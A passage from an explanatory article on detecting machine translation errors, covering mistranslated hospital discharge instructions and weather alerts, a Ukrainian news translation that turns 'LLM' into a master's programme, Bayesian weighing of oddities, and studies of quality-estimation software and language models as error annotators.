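The best-known examples of medical translation errors come from two older studies, *Assessing the Use of Google Translate* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) and *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021). Google Translate turned Coumadin, a blood thinner, into "soybean", and ibuprofen, a common painkiller, into an "anti-tank missile". Both terms are so out of place in medical advice that a model should notice them at once, although it could not safely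 guess which medicine the doctor meant.

Google Translate's accuracy varied a great deal by language in two studies cited by Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. One found that the tool translated 92% of Spanish and 81% of Chinese sentences accurately. The other found accuracy ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian.

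Newer software has the same weakness. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families and divided them into 148 passages. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the passages into four languages. Other translators graded the translations without knowing which came from the software. An error counted as clinically important if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

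| Language | Passages with a clinically important error, software | Same, professional translators | Fluency of the software's text (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 3.82 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 3.01 |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 3.02 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 2.08 |

The software was a dedicated neural translation system, not a large language model. The hospital's technical staff preferred it because they worried that a language model would invent content. The results therefore don't show how well a current language model would translate the same leaflets.

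Clumsy wording was still a useful warning here, since the Somali text was by far the least fluent and contained the most serious errors. But these are averages, so they don't show whether the clumsiest Somali passages were also the most dangerous.

The error rates also affect whether a model should flag individual passages or the whole document. Suppose a model catches 90% of the passages with serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 Spanish passages at the study's error rate, it would raise 63 justified flags and about 47 false alarms. In 1,000 Somali passages, it would raise 828 justified flags and only 4 false alarms, but more than half of the unflagged passages (92 of 168) would still contain a serious error. For the Somali leaflet, the model should therefore warn the family about the whole document and tell them to ask the hospital for an interpreter.

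Across whole sets of instructions, 59% of the professional Chinese translations contained at least one clinically important error, compared with 88% of the machine ones. Text labeled as human-translated is therefore less likely to contain such errors, but it can still have them.

Martos and colleagues illustrate their severity scale with errors that differ in how easy they are to spot:

- "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". This makes no sense, and a reader who knows what patients feel after surgery could guess the original.
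- A nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube". The sentence was about checking the tube before each feeding, so a reader with some medical knowledge could work out what it meant.
- "Yellow Zone: I do not feel good" lost the instruction that followed, which was to take rescue medicines. What remains is perfectly good language. A model might notice the gap if the plan's other zones still had instructions, but it could not tell which medicines were missing.

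Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translate four short sets of instructions, written by emergency physicians, into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Hospital translators found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate but none from ChatGPT-4. The average scores were close, at 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. The test used only four texts and September 2024 versions of the tools, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make dangerous mistakes. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found ChatGPT's error rate in Vietnamese unacceptably high for instructions about two kinds of children's surgery.

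In translating English instructions about bleeding in pregnancy into Albanian, Google Translate turned "dates" into "appointments". In pregnancy, "dates" often means how far along the pregnancy is. Hospital instructions often mention appointments, so a model that saw only the Albanian would have little reason to suspect an error. ChatGPT-4's translation of the same instructions left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate". A reader would take the figure to be the mother's. A normal fetal heart rate would be fast for an adult at rest, so a chatbot might tell a healthy woman that her heart was beating too fast.

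Acronyms caused trouble whether or not the software translated them. Google Translate left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English in both the Albanian and the Portuguese instructions. It converted another acronym into its Portuguese equivalent, which the translator said patients would not recognise. The translators also wanted medicine names to stay in English so that patients could identify them at an American pharmacy. A model explaining such instructions should therefore not treat every English word as an error. It can help more by explaining that "PCP" probably means the patient's regular doctor.

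### Weather warnings

Several working early-warning systems already use language models to translate warnings, according to *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (2025). The US National Weather Service started an AI translation programme in 2021. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme works and reports one clear case of a mistranslated alert, although the Weather Service's software did not cause the error.

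During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center published its key messages in Spanish on Facebook. The post correctly used *marejada ciclónica* for "storm surge", the rise in sea level that a storm pushes onto the coast. Facebook's automatic translation showed some English speakers "cyclonic dizziness". The error may come from the similar word *mareo*, which means dizziness or seasickness. Some readers left alarmed comments and others made jokes. The paper doesn't report that anyone made a wrong decision because of it.

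A model could recognise this error from the English alone, because dizziness is not a hazard that hurricane forecasts warn about. It could probably also work out the right term from the word "cyclonic" and the coastal setting. But a model trying to write a sensible summary might drop the strange phrase, leaving a summary that reads well but contains no warning of a storm surge. It could preserve the warning by flagging that the phrase probably means storm surge and pointing the reader to the Hurricane Center's English messages.

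For the Weather Service's own translations, bilingual forecasters or professional translators edit drafts produced by software. The software also reuses sentences that people have already approved. For urgent warnings, the system can translate and send the text without human editing. LILT, the company that built the software, measures how well the software's word predictions match the editors' final text. For two kinds of hurricane bulletin, this score rose from an estimated 65% before training on weather texts to 99% in 2023. LILT does not calculate the score for unedited translations, so the 99% figure does not cover urgent warnings sent without editing.

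To check those, the Weather Service has a separate model translate the text back into English and compares the result with the original. A good translation can score lower than a looser one because it comes back in different words. In the paper's example, the software's Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human translator's version, but it came back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and scored 0.723 on COMET. The French differed from the human version, but it came back as "Tropical weather forecast" and scored 0.942. The researchers deliberately chose a short phrase to show how the measures behave, so the example isn't an estimate of their reliability.

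Unusual wording in a weather alert may be correct. Forecasters in Puerto Rico had long used *tronada* for "thunderstorm", a word that Cubans and Mexicans on the Weather Service's staff did not recognise. The programme now prefers *tormenta eléctrica*. Some alert systems cannot transmit every accented letter, so the Weather Service simplifies its Spanish phone alerts to avoid those letters. A model that treats regional words or unaccented spelling as signs of mistranslation will wrongly flag correct alerts.

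Each translated product on the Weather Service's website carries a notice that it may contain errors and omissions, and that the English text is the authorised version. The notice does not identify which sentences may be wrong, and a family that cannot read English cannot check the translation against the original. A model given the translation can fetch the English text and compare the two.

### What it would have taken to catch the errors

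The translation alone was enough to raise suspicion about the Karnataka death notice, "cyclonic dizziness", the changes in "poetry" and the driver's garbled answer in Pennsylvania. The same is true of a Canadian example in The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, a road sign telling cyclists to ride single file. The French version used *un seul fichier*, with a word for a file of documents. Anyone who knows both languages can work out the original English phrase from the odd French.

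Other errors could be detected only with the source text, including "appointments" for "dates", the missing rescue medicines and the inserted "terrorists". Checking NHK's subtitles required both the English and some knowledge of how NHK names the islands. With very short texts, even the source may not be enough. A presentation on Canada's government translation tool, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, gives "Bin" translated as *Poubelle* (rubbish bin) as an example of an error. "Bin" could have meant a storage container, a person's name or something else, depending on the document it came from.

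In the arrest over "good morning", the original Arabic was available, but nobody asked someone who could read it. A current language model that reads Arabic might have caught the mistake, but a decision to arrest somebody would still justify asking an Arabic speaker. A Somali speaker also needed to check the Somali instructions. Giving a model the English original would help only if the model could read Somali well enough to compare the two.

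Cases that reach the news probably make translation errors look easier to catch than they are. Siddaramaiah could object to the false report of his death, an NHK employee noticed the Chinese subtitles, and the construction worker could correct the error when police questioned him. A patient who reads "appointments" and believes it would not know there was an error to report. The hospital studies are better evidence of how common such errors are, because translators graded every passage, including those nobody had complained about.

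## Spotting an error from the translation alone

A model that has only the translated text can't confirm what the original meant. It can still do a *translation-only check*, which means assessing whether the text makes sense and, where it doesn't, whether mistranslation is the best explanation.

A check based on the translation alone can never be complete, as Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) explain in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. A reader can judge fluency from the translation by itself, but judging adequacy, which is how well the translation preserves the meaning of the source, requires both texts. A translation-only check can therefore produce at most a well-founded suspicion, sometimes with a good guess at the original wording.

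### Five questions

1. Does each name fit its role? Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, give an example from a talk by a film-maker who lost his film negatives in a fire. One film, *Sputnik*, survived because its negative was downtown. A translation system's version began "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city". Spaghetti has no nationality, so at least one of the two words is wrong.
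2. Does each acronym fit its sentence? The model should put the full expansion into the sentence and read the result, then try the other terms that share those letters.
3. Do numbers, dates and places agree across the text? The Danish legal question that turned 200 acres into 200 hectares fails this test.
4. Does the claim fit what is known? Hurricane forecasts don't warn of dizziness. This question is the least reliable of the five for news, since much of what makes something news is that nobody expected it.
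5. Which source word could have produced both the odd reading and a sensible one? Martindale and colleagues mention a Facebook post translated from Chinese with the phrase "blowing a little more cow". The Chinese for "blow cow" is an idiom for bragging, so a single phrase accounts for the strange English and also gives the sentence a normal meaning.

The fifth question separates a likely mistranslation from a claim that is merely surprising. A model has reason to suspect the translation if it can identify a specific cause, such as a word with two senses, a pair of similar spellings, an idiom or an ambiguous acronym, that would turn a sensible sentence into the odd one it was given. Thinking of a more ordinary sentence that the writer might have meant is not enough, and "correcting" the text on that basis would replace the surprising claim with what the model expected.

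Spotting an error from the translation alone takes some knowledge of the source language. A model that reads odd Ukrainian translated from English can easily guess at the original wording, but with a text translated from Dinka, it may not know which words are easy to confuse.

### A Ukrainian article about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept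 of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) and the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarise it. Neither summary mentions translation, and there is no known link between the incident and a translation error.

The translation errors are in a Ukrainian article about the incident, *Глюки ШІ мало не спровокували військову операцію США* (roughly, "AI glitches nearly provoked a US military operation"), published on 21 September by the news site Internetua (Сизов, 2026). The article appears to be a machine translation from TechCrunch, an American technology news site. Its photograph and links come from TechCrunch, and the expert it quotes had replied to TechCrunch in writing. The analysis below uses only the Ukrainian text, as a model given only the translation would have to, so anything it says about the English wording is inferred.

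The expert, an army veteran at the research organisation GovAI, wants service members to understand the uncertainty inherent in "the licensing master's programme (LLM)". A degree course doesn't belong in an article about a chatbot, and its uncertainty has no obvious connection to the use of force. In writing about AI, LLM stands for "large language model", but LL.M. is also the usual abbreviation for a Master of Laws degree, which explains the "master's programme". With "large language model" restored, the sentence says that soldiers should know how unreliable language models can be. The acronym doesn't explain "licensing", which isn't part of the degree's name either, but a model could still correct this error with near certainty, helped by the "(LLM)" kept in the translation.

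According to the article, the Pentagon has described AI as a considerable advantage in speeding up the "chain of murders", so that commanders can respond in time. The Pentagon would not use that phrase to praise its own software, though a critic might. The English military term "kill chain" means the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and translating it word for word gives roughly the Ukrainian phrase. Readers who know the term will recognise it, but others may take the phrase for a startling admission.

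Outside evidence supports this reading. The web address behind the Ukrainian words contains "kill-chain", and Schuler quotes the phrase "kill chain execution" from a Pentagon strategy. Software that converts web pages to plain text often discards link addresses, which removes this piece of the original English before a model sees the text.

In the article's opening sentence, officials are alarmed to discover that a chatbot had picked up the intelligence behind the operation. The sentence reads smoothly, and no word looks out of place, since armed forces pick up intelligence all the time.

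A reader can spot the problem only by comparing the sentence with the rest of the article. Officials called off the operation because of this discovery, but genuine intelligence picked up by a chatbot would be a poor reason to stop. According to the headline, AI glitches were to blame. Further down in the article, the information turns out to be false and to come from the chatbot's mistake about the cargo. The chatbot must therefore have produced the false claim, and "picked up" is probably a mistranslation of a verb that means "produced".

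The Ukrainian verb could be a translation of several English verbs, and the article doesn't show which. The model can be fairly confident about what happened without knowing the original word, so it should flag the problem with the meaning and not present a guess at the original wording as a quotation. It should also allow that the original English may have been loosely worded. If a news feed passed on only the first paragraph, the model would have much less context and could easily report that a chatbot had intercepted intelligence about a Chinese ship.

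Other phrases in the article call for less action, or none:

- "This almost-failure" is a strange name for an operation that officials stopped in time. "Near miss" would explain it, but the error misleads nobody.
- *Радіорозвідка*, literally "radio intelligence", sounds odd in English, but it is an ordinary Ukrainian term for intercepting communications. Flagging it would be a false alarm.
- The chatbot misidentified the ship's "cargo manifest" in the Ukrainian and its cargo in Schuler's account. This could be a translation slip or TechCrunch's own wording. It doesn't change the story.
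- The expert's surname is Стеклер, which could be Stekler or Steckler in Latin letters. A model writing in English should look the name up, or mark the spelling as uncertain.

The article's most surprising claim is that a chatbot's mistake nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship, but this is unlikely to be a translation error. No ambiguous English word would turn an ordinary story into this one, and nearly every paragraph depends on the claim. The English reports contain it too. A model that went by surprise alone would flag it before "picked up".

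### How much an oddity should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this reasoning. Let C mean that a passage is mistranslated, and O that it contains a particular oddity. Then

P(C | O) / P(not C | O) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(O | C) / P(O | not C)].

The first factor on the right is the odds of a mistranslation before the model detects anything odd. The second, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the oddity is in a mistranslated passage than in a correct one.

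If 1 passage in 20 is mistranslated, the starting odds of mistranslation are 1 to 19. An oddity that is 10 times more likely to appear in a mistranslated passage than in a correct one raises the odds to 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. An oddity that is 100 times more likely raises the probability to 100/119, or about 84%. These inputs are illustrative, and real values depend on the translation system, the languages and the kind of text.

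| Share of passages mistranslated | Probability after an oddity 10 times likelier under mistranslation | Probability after one 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 34% | 84% |
| 1 in 5 | 71% | 96% |

The starting error rate matters as much as how odd a passage looks. A model can estimate that rate from the source language, any label naming the translation system, and errors it has already found in the same document. The error about the licensing master's programme is strong evidence that nobody who understood the subject checked the Ukrainian article. If finding it raises the model's estimate of the error rate in the other passages from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, an oddity as weak as the one around "picked up" becomes worth reporting.

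The fifth question on the list concerns the likelihood ratio. "Licensing master's programme" is likely to appear if a translator mishandled "LLM" and almost impossible in a correct translation of an article about chatbots, so its ratio is far above 100. The near-boarding of the ship has a ratio close to 1, because a mistranslation explains it no better than a real event does.

An oddity in a translated passage is stronger evidence of an error than smooth prose is of accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 passages are mistranslated, and that a particular oddity appears in 40% of the mistranslated passages and 4% of the others. It then appears in 20 mistranslated passages and 38 correct ones, so 34% of the passages with the oddity are mistranslated. Of the 942 passages without it, 30 are also mistranslated, so finding no oddity lowers the risk of error only from 5% to 3.2%.

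A model can multiply the likelihood ratios of several oddities only if the oddities are independent. For example, five clumsy phrases by one writer with an unusual style are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### How well readers do without the source

Martindale and colleagues measured the "believability" of translations, or how likely a reader who cannot understand the source thinks a translation is to match it. They had 63 professional translators score English machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. For each passage, the translators first scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then scored accuracy against the source. A passage counted as fluent, believable or accurate if its score was above average.

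The translators believed 93% of the fluent passages but only 10% of the clumsy ones. They believed about 22% of the inaccurate passages, which means they doubted nearly four in five without looking at the source. That is a better result than the studies of museum visitors and news readers would suggest.

But the published percentages imply that readers also doubted about 17% of the accurate passages, so they were roughly four and a half times as likely to doubt an inaccurate passage as an accurate one. If 1 in 20 passages contained an error, equally reliable doubt about a passage would raise its probability of error to only about 19%. This comparison is rough because "inaccurate" here meant below average, not seriously wrong.

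Passages that the translators disbelieved often contained strange phrases, such as "kidney steel", or illogical statements, such as "my son is the vending machine". Awkward expressions like "he set me a date" made a passage less fluent but not necessarily unbelievable. In the Arabic translations, readers believed 18% of the clumsy passages. A model should therefore treat a statement that makes no sense as stronger evidence of a translation error than one that is badly phrased. Martindale and colleagues based this contrast on an informal look at a sample of passages and call for further analysis.

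Some wrong translations gave readers no reason to doubt them. Another system translated the *Sputnik* sentence as a claim that "putnik" was an interactive film. This omits the one fact that mattered, that the film survived, but it sounds far more reasonable than the version with spaghetti.

Today's translations are probably harder to judge than the ones in this study. The researchers chose older systems that they expected to produce many fluent but wrong translations, and the Korean system was weak. Readers believed 26% of the inaccurate passages from the Arabic system, which had the most training data, 22% from the Korean system, which had the least, and 19% from the Farsi system. More training data may make the remaining errors more convincing, but these figures don't show a clear pattern.

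Smooth English doesn't show that a translation system was well trained. The GDELT Project found that even a small experimental system trained on little text can produce English that looks almost flawless at first glance.

### Software that ignores the source

Software can appear to estimate translation quality very well without the source. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, trained models to predict how much of a translation a professional editor would have to change. The models were built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Some received both the source and the translation, and others only the translation. On five of eight test sets, the translation-only models did at least 90% as well as those given both.

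This result shows a weakness in the models that had the source, which they hardly used. When the researchers shuffled the source sentences so that each translation was paired with an unrelated one, the models still gave fluent translations high scores. They had learned to recognise good writing and simple sentences.

The models had also learned quirks of the test material. Much of the German text came from a computer manual, full of sentences like "Click X to go to Y". About 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and nearly three-quarters of those needed little editing, so a model could score well by giving high ratings to translations with quotation marks.

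These models were also bad at finding poor translations, the task that matters most here. In one English–German test, 15.8% of the translations needed heavy editing, and the model given both the source and the translation identified only about one in seven of them. Most of the translations it had learned from were good, so it rarely predicted anything else.

The amount of editing a translation needs is a poor measure of how much harm its errors do. In an English–Chinese example from Sun and colleagues, the translation had "statue" where the source meant "figurehead". The translation would pass as good because an editor would change only one word, but people who judged its meaning gave it 24 out of 100. The researchers built a new dataset of translations scored for meaning, hoping it would be harder to do well on without reading both texts.

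*PreQuEL* (2022) disputes part of this interpretation. It predicts a translation's quality from the source alone, before the translation exists. An ideal predictor could simulate the translation system and identify where it would fail, so success with only one text doesn't necessarily come from a flaw in the data. The paper also finds that the weakness Sun and colleagues identified isn't specific to editing scores, so switching to human ratings doesn't remove it. Both papers agree that a quality estimation system should use both the source and the translation.

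A language model that reads only the translation can use what it knows about how translators go wrong, for example that they confuse "LLM" with a law degree, as evidence about whether a passage is accurate. It shouldn't treat a general sense that the prose is good as evidence.

Newer scoring software can also make little use of the source. COMET is a neural network that scores a translation using both the source and a human translation. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the human translation with an unrelated sentence. For German into English, the average COMET score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source, but to 0.428 with the wrong human translation. Across the language pairs they tested, the wrong human translation lowered the score more than the wrong source did in 99.5% of cases. A fairly high score with the wrong source is understandable,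 because COMET still had a matching human translation. But giving a checker the source text doesn't guarantee that its output depends on that text.

None of these studies measured how often a current language model catches errors from the translation alone. Such a model has far more world knowledge than BERT did and would have little trouble recognising "licensing master's programme" as an error. Its advantage is smaller when the wrong version is as believable as the right one.

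### Errors without a trace, and correct text that looks wrong

However much a model knows, it cannot detect an error from the translation alone if the wrong text is consistent and believable. If "appointments" replaces "dates" in hospital instructions, or $10 a pound becomes $10 a kilogram, the answers to all five questions are still acceptable. The same happens with an example from Gain and colleagues, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the proposal could be either man's and the translation assigns it to Mohan.

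A model that finds nothing odd should not tell the user that the translation is accurate. It can say that it found no sign of an error but had no original to check the translation against.

Correct translations can also look wrong, because people say strange things in talks and a faithful translation preserves them. Martindale and colleagues include an accurate passage, "I am the emperor of orange," that readers disbelieved.

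Recent news causes the same trouble. A model whose training ended before the war with Iran may take a correct report of the fighting for a translation error. If the article's date shows that an event could have happened after training ended, the model's unfamiliarity with it is almost no evidence of a mistranslation.

Names and conventions that are rare in English-language text can also cause false alarms. Goodluck Jonathan was president of Nigeria, but "Goodluck" looks like a name that software has translated as ordinary words. Indian writers write 1,00,000 for the number that British and American writers write as 100,000. Ethiopia's calendar has thirteen months and runs seven or eight years behind the one used in Europe, so a date that seems impossible, or a year that contradicts another source, may be right. Many Indonesians have only one name, so a missing surname doesn't mean that the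 translator dropped it.

Unfamiliar material looks odd to the model whether or not the translation is correct, which pushes the likelihood ratio down towards 1. The model may mistakenly treat the oddity as strong evidence of an error. At a starting error rate of 1 in 20, an oddity with a true ratio of 2 raises the probability of error to just under 10%. A model that took the ratio to be 100 would put the probability at 84%, and would keep warning readers about correct reports from the parts of the world least familiar to it.

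## Checking the translation against its source

A model that has the original text beside the translation can see which foreign word produced an odd English one instead of guessing. It can also catch errors that can't be detected from the English alone. For example, the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" means "We don't speak Italian". If the translation reads "I don't speak Spanish!", the model can see from the Italian that the translation names the wrong language and changes "we" to "I".

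*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show what checking software can do. The software can score the sentence (25% in this case), mark the wrong words, or write a corrected version. The paper reports on a yearly competition at WMT, a machine translation conference. The competition supplies much of the evidence on how well such software works.

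### From a score to a list of errors

COMETKiwi, which dates from 2022, is a common example of quality estimation (QE) software that gives only a score. It works in three steps:

1. It joins the source and the translation into one sequence and splits the sequence into tokens.
2. An encoder, a neural network trained on text in many languages, converts each token into a list of numbers. These numbers depend on all the other tokens in both texts, so the ones for "Spanish" can reflect the presence of *italiano*.
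3. A smaller network turns the numbers into one predicted quality score.

Developers train the system on translations that people have already scored. If sᵢ is the human score for translation i and ŝᵢ is the prediction, training adjusts the system to reduce

(1/N) × Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)².

The system learns whatever predicts human scores, and this procedure doesn't require it to compare names. This is how the models that Sun and colleagues tested came to give high scores to fluent sentences even when the source was unrelated. Lavie and colleagues report that current evaluation software can still score fluent text too highly when it has little to do with the original.

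A score can serve as a warning if somebody chooses a cut-off. The Alan Turing Institute's *Critical Error Detection for Machine Translation* chooses a cut-off for COMETKiwi scores, which run from 0 to 1, on one set of translations and applies it to another. But a model reading a translation can't tell from a score of 0.6 whether the translator got a name wrong or wrote a clumsy sentence.

xCOMET, a later program, predicts a score and also marks *error spans*, the exact words that are wrong, as minor, major or critical. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompactQE* that it does not identify the type of each error.

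A large language model can also identify the type of each error. The usual prompt contains the source, the translation, a list of error types, a definition of each severity level, and an instruction to list the errors in a fixed format. For the Italian sentence, the model might return "Spanish" as a major mistranslation and "I" as a minor one. Guttmann and colleagues also ask the model for the matching words in the source, so that it can report an omission, where the translation contains no words to mark.

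### Why one wrong name barely changes the score

Many of these prompts follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that professional annotators use to mark and classify errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, give the standard formula:

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors.

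Dividing the total penalty by the number of sentences makes it possible to compare texts of different lengths. For example, a 50-sentence article about a trial might have two translations. The first names the wrong man as the defendant in one sentence, an error with a penalty of 5, and is otherwise perfect, so its average penalty is 5/50, or 0.1. The second's only errors are ten clumsy phrases, each a minor error with a penalty of 1, so its average penalty is 10/50, or 0.2. By this measure the second translation is twice as bad, although only the first misidentifies the defendant.

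Averaging COMETKiwi's scores has the same effect. If 49 sentences score 0.90 and the one with the wrong name scores 0.60, the article's average is 0.894, and a drop of 0.006 is too small for anyone to investigate.

A model working from a translation should therefore look at the worst error in the passages it uses, not the document's average. Even within one sentence, the weights are a poor guide to harm, because a wrong drug name and a badly garbled description of the waiting room can each count as one major error.

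### How closely scores match human judgement

In the 2025 competition, which covered 16 language pairs, large language models were the best at ranking whole translation systems. On single passages, older measures that compare a translation with a human one did better. A model given translated text needs to judge single passages and has no human translation to compare them with. Guttmann and colleagues found a similar split in two small open models, which ranked systems much better than COMETKiwi did but agreed with people on single passages less well than dedicated scoring software did.

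Language models also did better on single passages in the 2026 results. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces these results for eight translation directions. One measure correlates the differences between the software's scores with the differences between human scores. Without a human translation to consult, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, compared with 0.426 for COMETKiwi. The largest version of xCOMET reached 0.540 even with a human translation. The organisers used a different measure in 2025, so the figures cannot show how much the models improved.

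Human scores are an unreliable standard for this kind of comparison. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Tencent's own scoring method, which uses language models, varied by only 3.3 points when repeated, but it was not much more accurate. It agreed with the experts on which of two translations was better in 60% of pairs, compared with 55% for the average annotator. With a cut-off of 70 points, for example, many passages would pass or fail depending on who scored them.

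### Asking only whether there is a serious error

A yes-or-no question avoids some of these difficulties. WMT introduced the task in 2021, with machine-translated Wikipedia comments in which annotators had marked real critical errors. The usual score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of errors caught, FN the number missed, FP the number of false alarms and TN the number of good translations passed, then

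MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The best entry for English into German in 2021 reached 0.55.

In February 2026 Chopra and colleagues published a comparison of models of different sizes, again for English into German. They tried a short instruction, an instruction with examples, a longer instruction written for each model family, and further training on about 170,000 labelled pairs. The table gives some of their MCC scores, with one older encoder for comparison. The last column shows scores on a dataset built largely from planted errors.

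| Model and method | WMT 2021 errors | WMT 2022 errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, an encoder | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short instruction | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short instruction | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Training made the biggest difference. With a short instruction, larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Adding examples helped the smallest model most, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 0.16 to 0.26 on the 2021 errors, while GPT-4o rose only from 0.33 to 0.35. A longer instruction raised GPT-4o to 0.41, and taking the majority of three answers raised it to 0.42, which was still below the encoder's score.

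The gap between the columns matters more than the ranking of the models. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on planted errors but poor on the subtler errors in the 2021 data, so success on planted errors is weak evidence that a model can detect subtler ones.

A model with an MCC of 0.51 can also miss many errors and raise many false alarms. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 300 of the 1,000 pairs in the 2021 data used for this test had a critical error. Together with the other published scores, this implies that the trained GPT-4o-mini caught about 195 of the 300 errors (65%) and wrongly flagged about 105 of the 700 good translations (15%). If only one passage in 100 had a critical error, the same rates would produce 65 correct flags and 1,485 false alarms in 10,000 passages.

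These are 2024 and 2025 models tested on one language pair, and newer models may do considerably better. The 2025 study tested even smaller models that can run on a laptop. Gemma 3-1B took about 0.4 seconds to check a sentence pair and reached 0.38 on the 2021 errors after training. Models with fewer than 0.6 billion parameters tended to miss wrong names and numbers, which are among the most important errors for a model reading the translation to catch.

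### Finding the exact words

To tell a user which name or figure to doubt, a model has to locate the error. Researchers usually measure this with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked spans that are right) with recall (the share of real error spans that the system marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Thellmann and colleagues took 225 of their translated exam questions, 25 in each of nine languages, and compared automatic marks with those made by professional translators and linguists. An automatic mark counted as correct if its overlap with a human mark covered at least 80% of the shorter of the two.

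| System | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Judging by the averages, roughly seven in ten of GPT-5.2's marks matched a human mark, compared with about one in four for xCOMET-XXL. GPT-5.2 still missed more than half of the human marks, and its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language. A flag from such a model is therefore worth checking, but an unflagged passage could still be wrong. Only one person annotated each language, so the study doesn't measure how well two professionals would have agreed.

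Some of the disagreement was about errors in the English source. One question has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. A checker that blames the translator has found a real problem but given the wrong cause. The user needs to know that the original contains the same error, so going back to it won't help.

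The 2025 WMT results look much worse. The best system had an F1 of 13.5%, while a second human annotator scored 47.5% against the first. But this competition counted individual characters and gave only half credit if the severity was wrong, so a system could find the right phrase and still lose points for marking one word too many. Human agreement was also only 12% for English into Japanese, but 78% for English into Egyptian Arabic, where annotators marked many whole passages as errors because they were in the wrong dialect. WMT (2026) has since made finding and marking errors Task 1 of its evaluation competition.

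Almaghout and colleagues help explain which errors cause the low scores. They compared four language models with human annotators on English–German and Chinese–English text. For major errors, two annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.45, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with annotators at 0.43. For minor errors, the annotators' F1 was 0.33 and the best model's was 0.17. Weak results on minor errors matter little if the aim is to flag critical ones.

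Omissions are a more worrying exception. The annotators agreed on these at 0.36. Gemini came close at 0.30, but the other models scored between 0.06 and 0.15. To catch a missing instruction such as "take rescue medicines", a model may need to check separately, sentence by sentence, that the source's content appears in the translation.

Both studies of language models as annotators also suggest that it is useful to search the translation for the words a model quotes as errors. Almaghout and colleagues asked the models to give the position of each error as character numbers, and at least 80% of those positions did not match the quoted words. Searching for the quoted words fixed most of these mismatches. Guttmann and colleagues used such a search to discard reported errors whose quoted words weren't in the translation, and also removed duplicates. For Czech into German, these two steps eliminated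 half of the errors reported by the small model Qwen3-VL-30B and 7% of those from Gemini 3 Flash.

### When the model finds too much

Language models that list errors often list too many. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) reports that GPT-4o marked an average of 3.29 errors per passage in Chinese–English translations, while human annotators marked 1.59. The gap was proportionally wider for major errors, at about 1.3 per passage compared with 0.3.

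Many of the additional errors were real but subtle. A Chinese sentence meaning that a battery is in use became "The battery is working", and GPT-4o marked "working" as a major error. The two statements differ, since a battery can work without being in use, but hardly any reader would need a warning about it.

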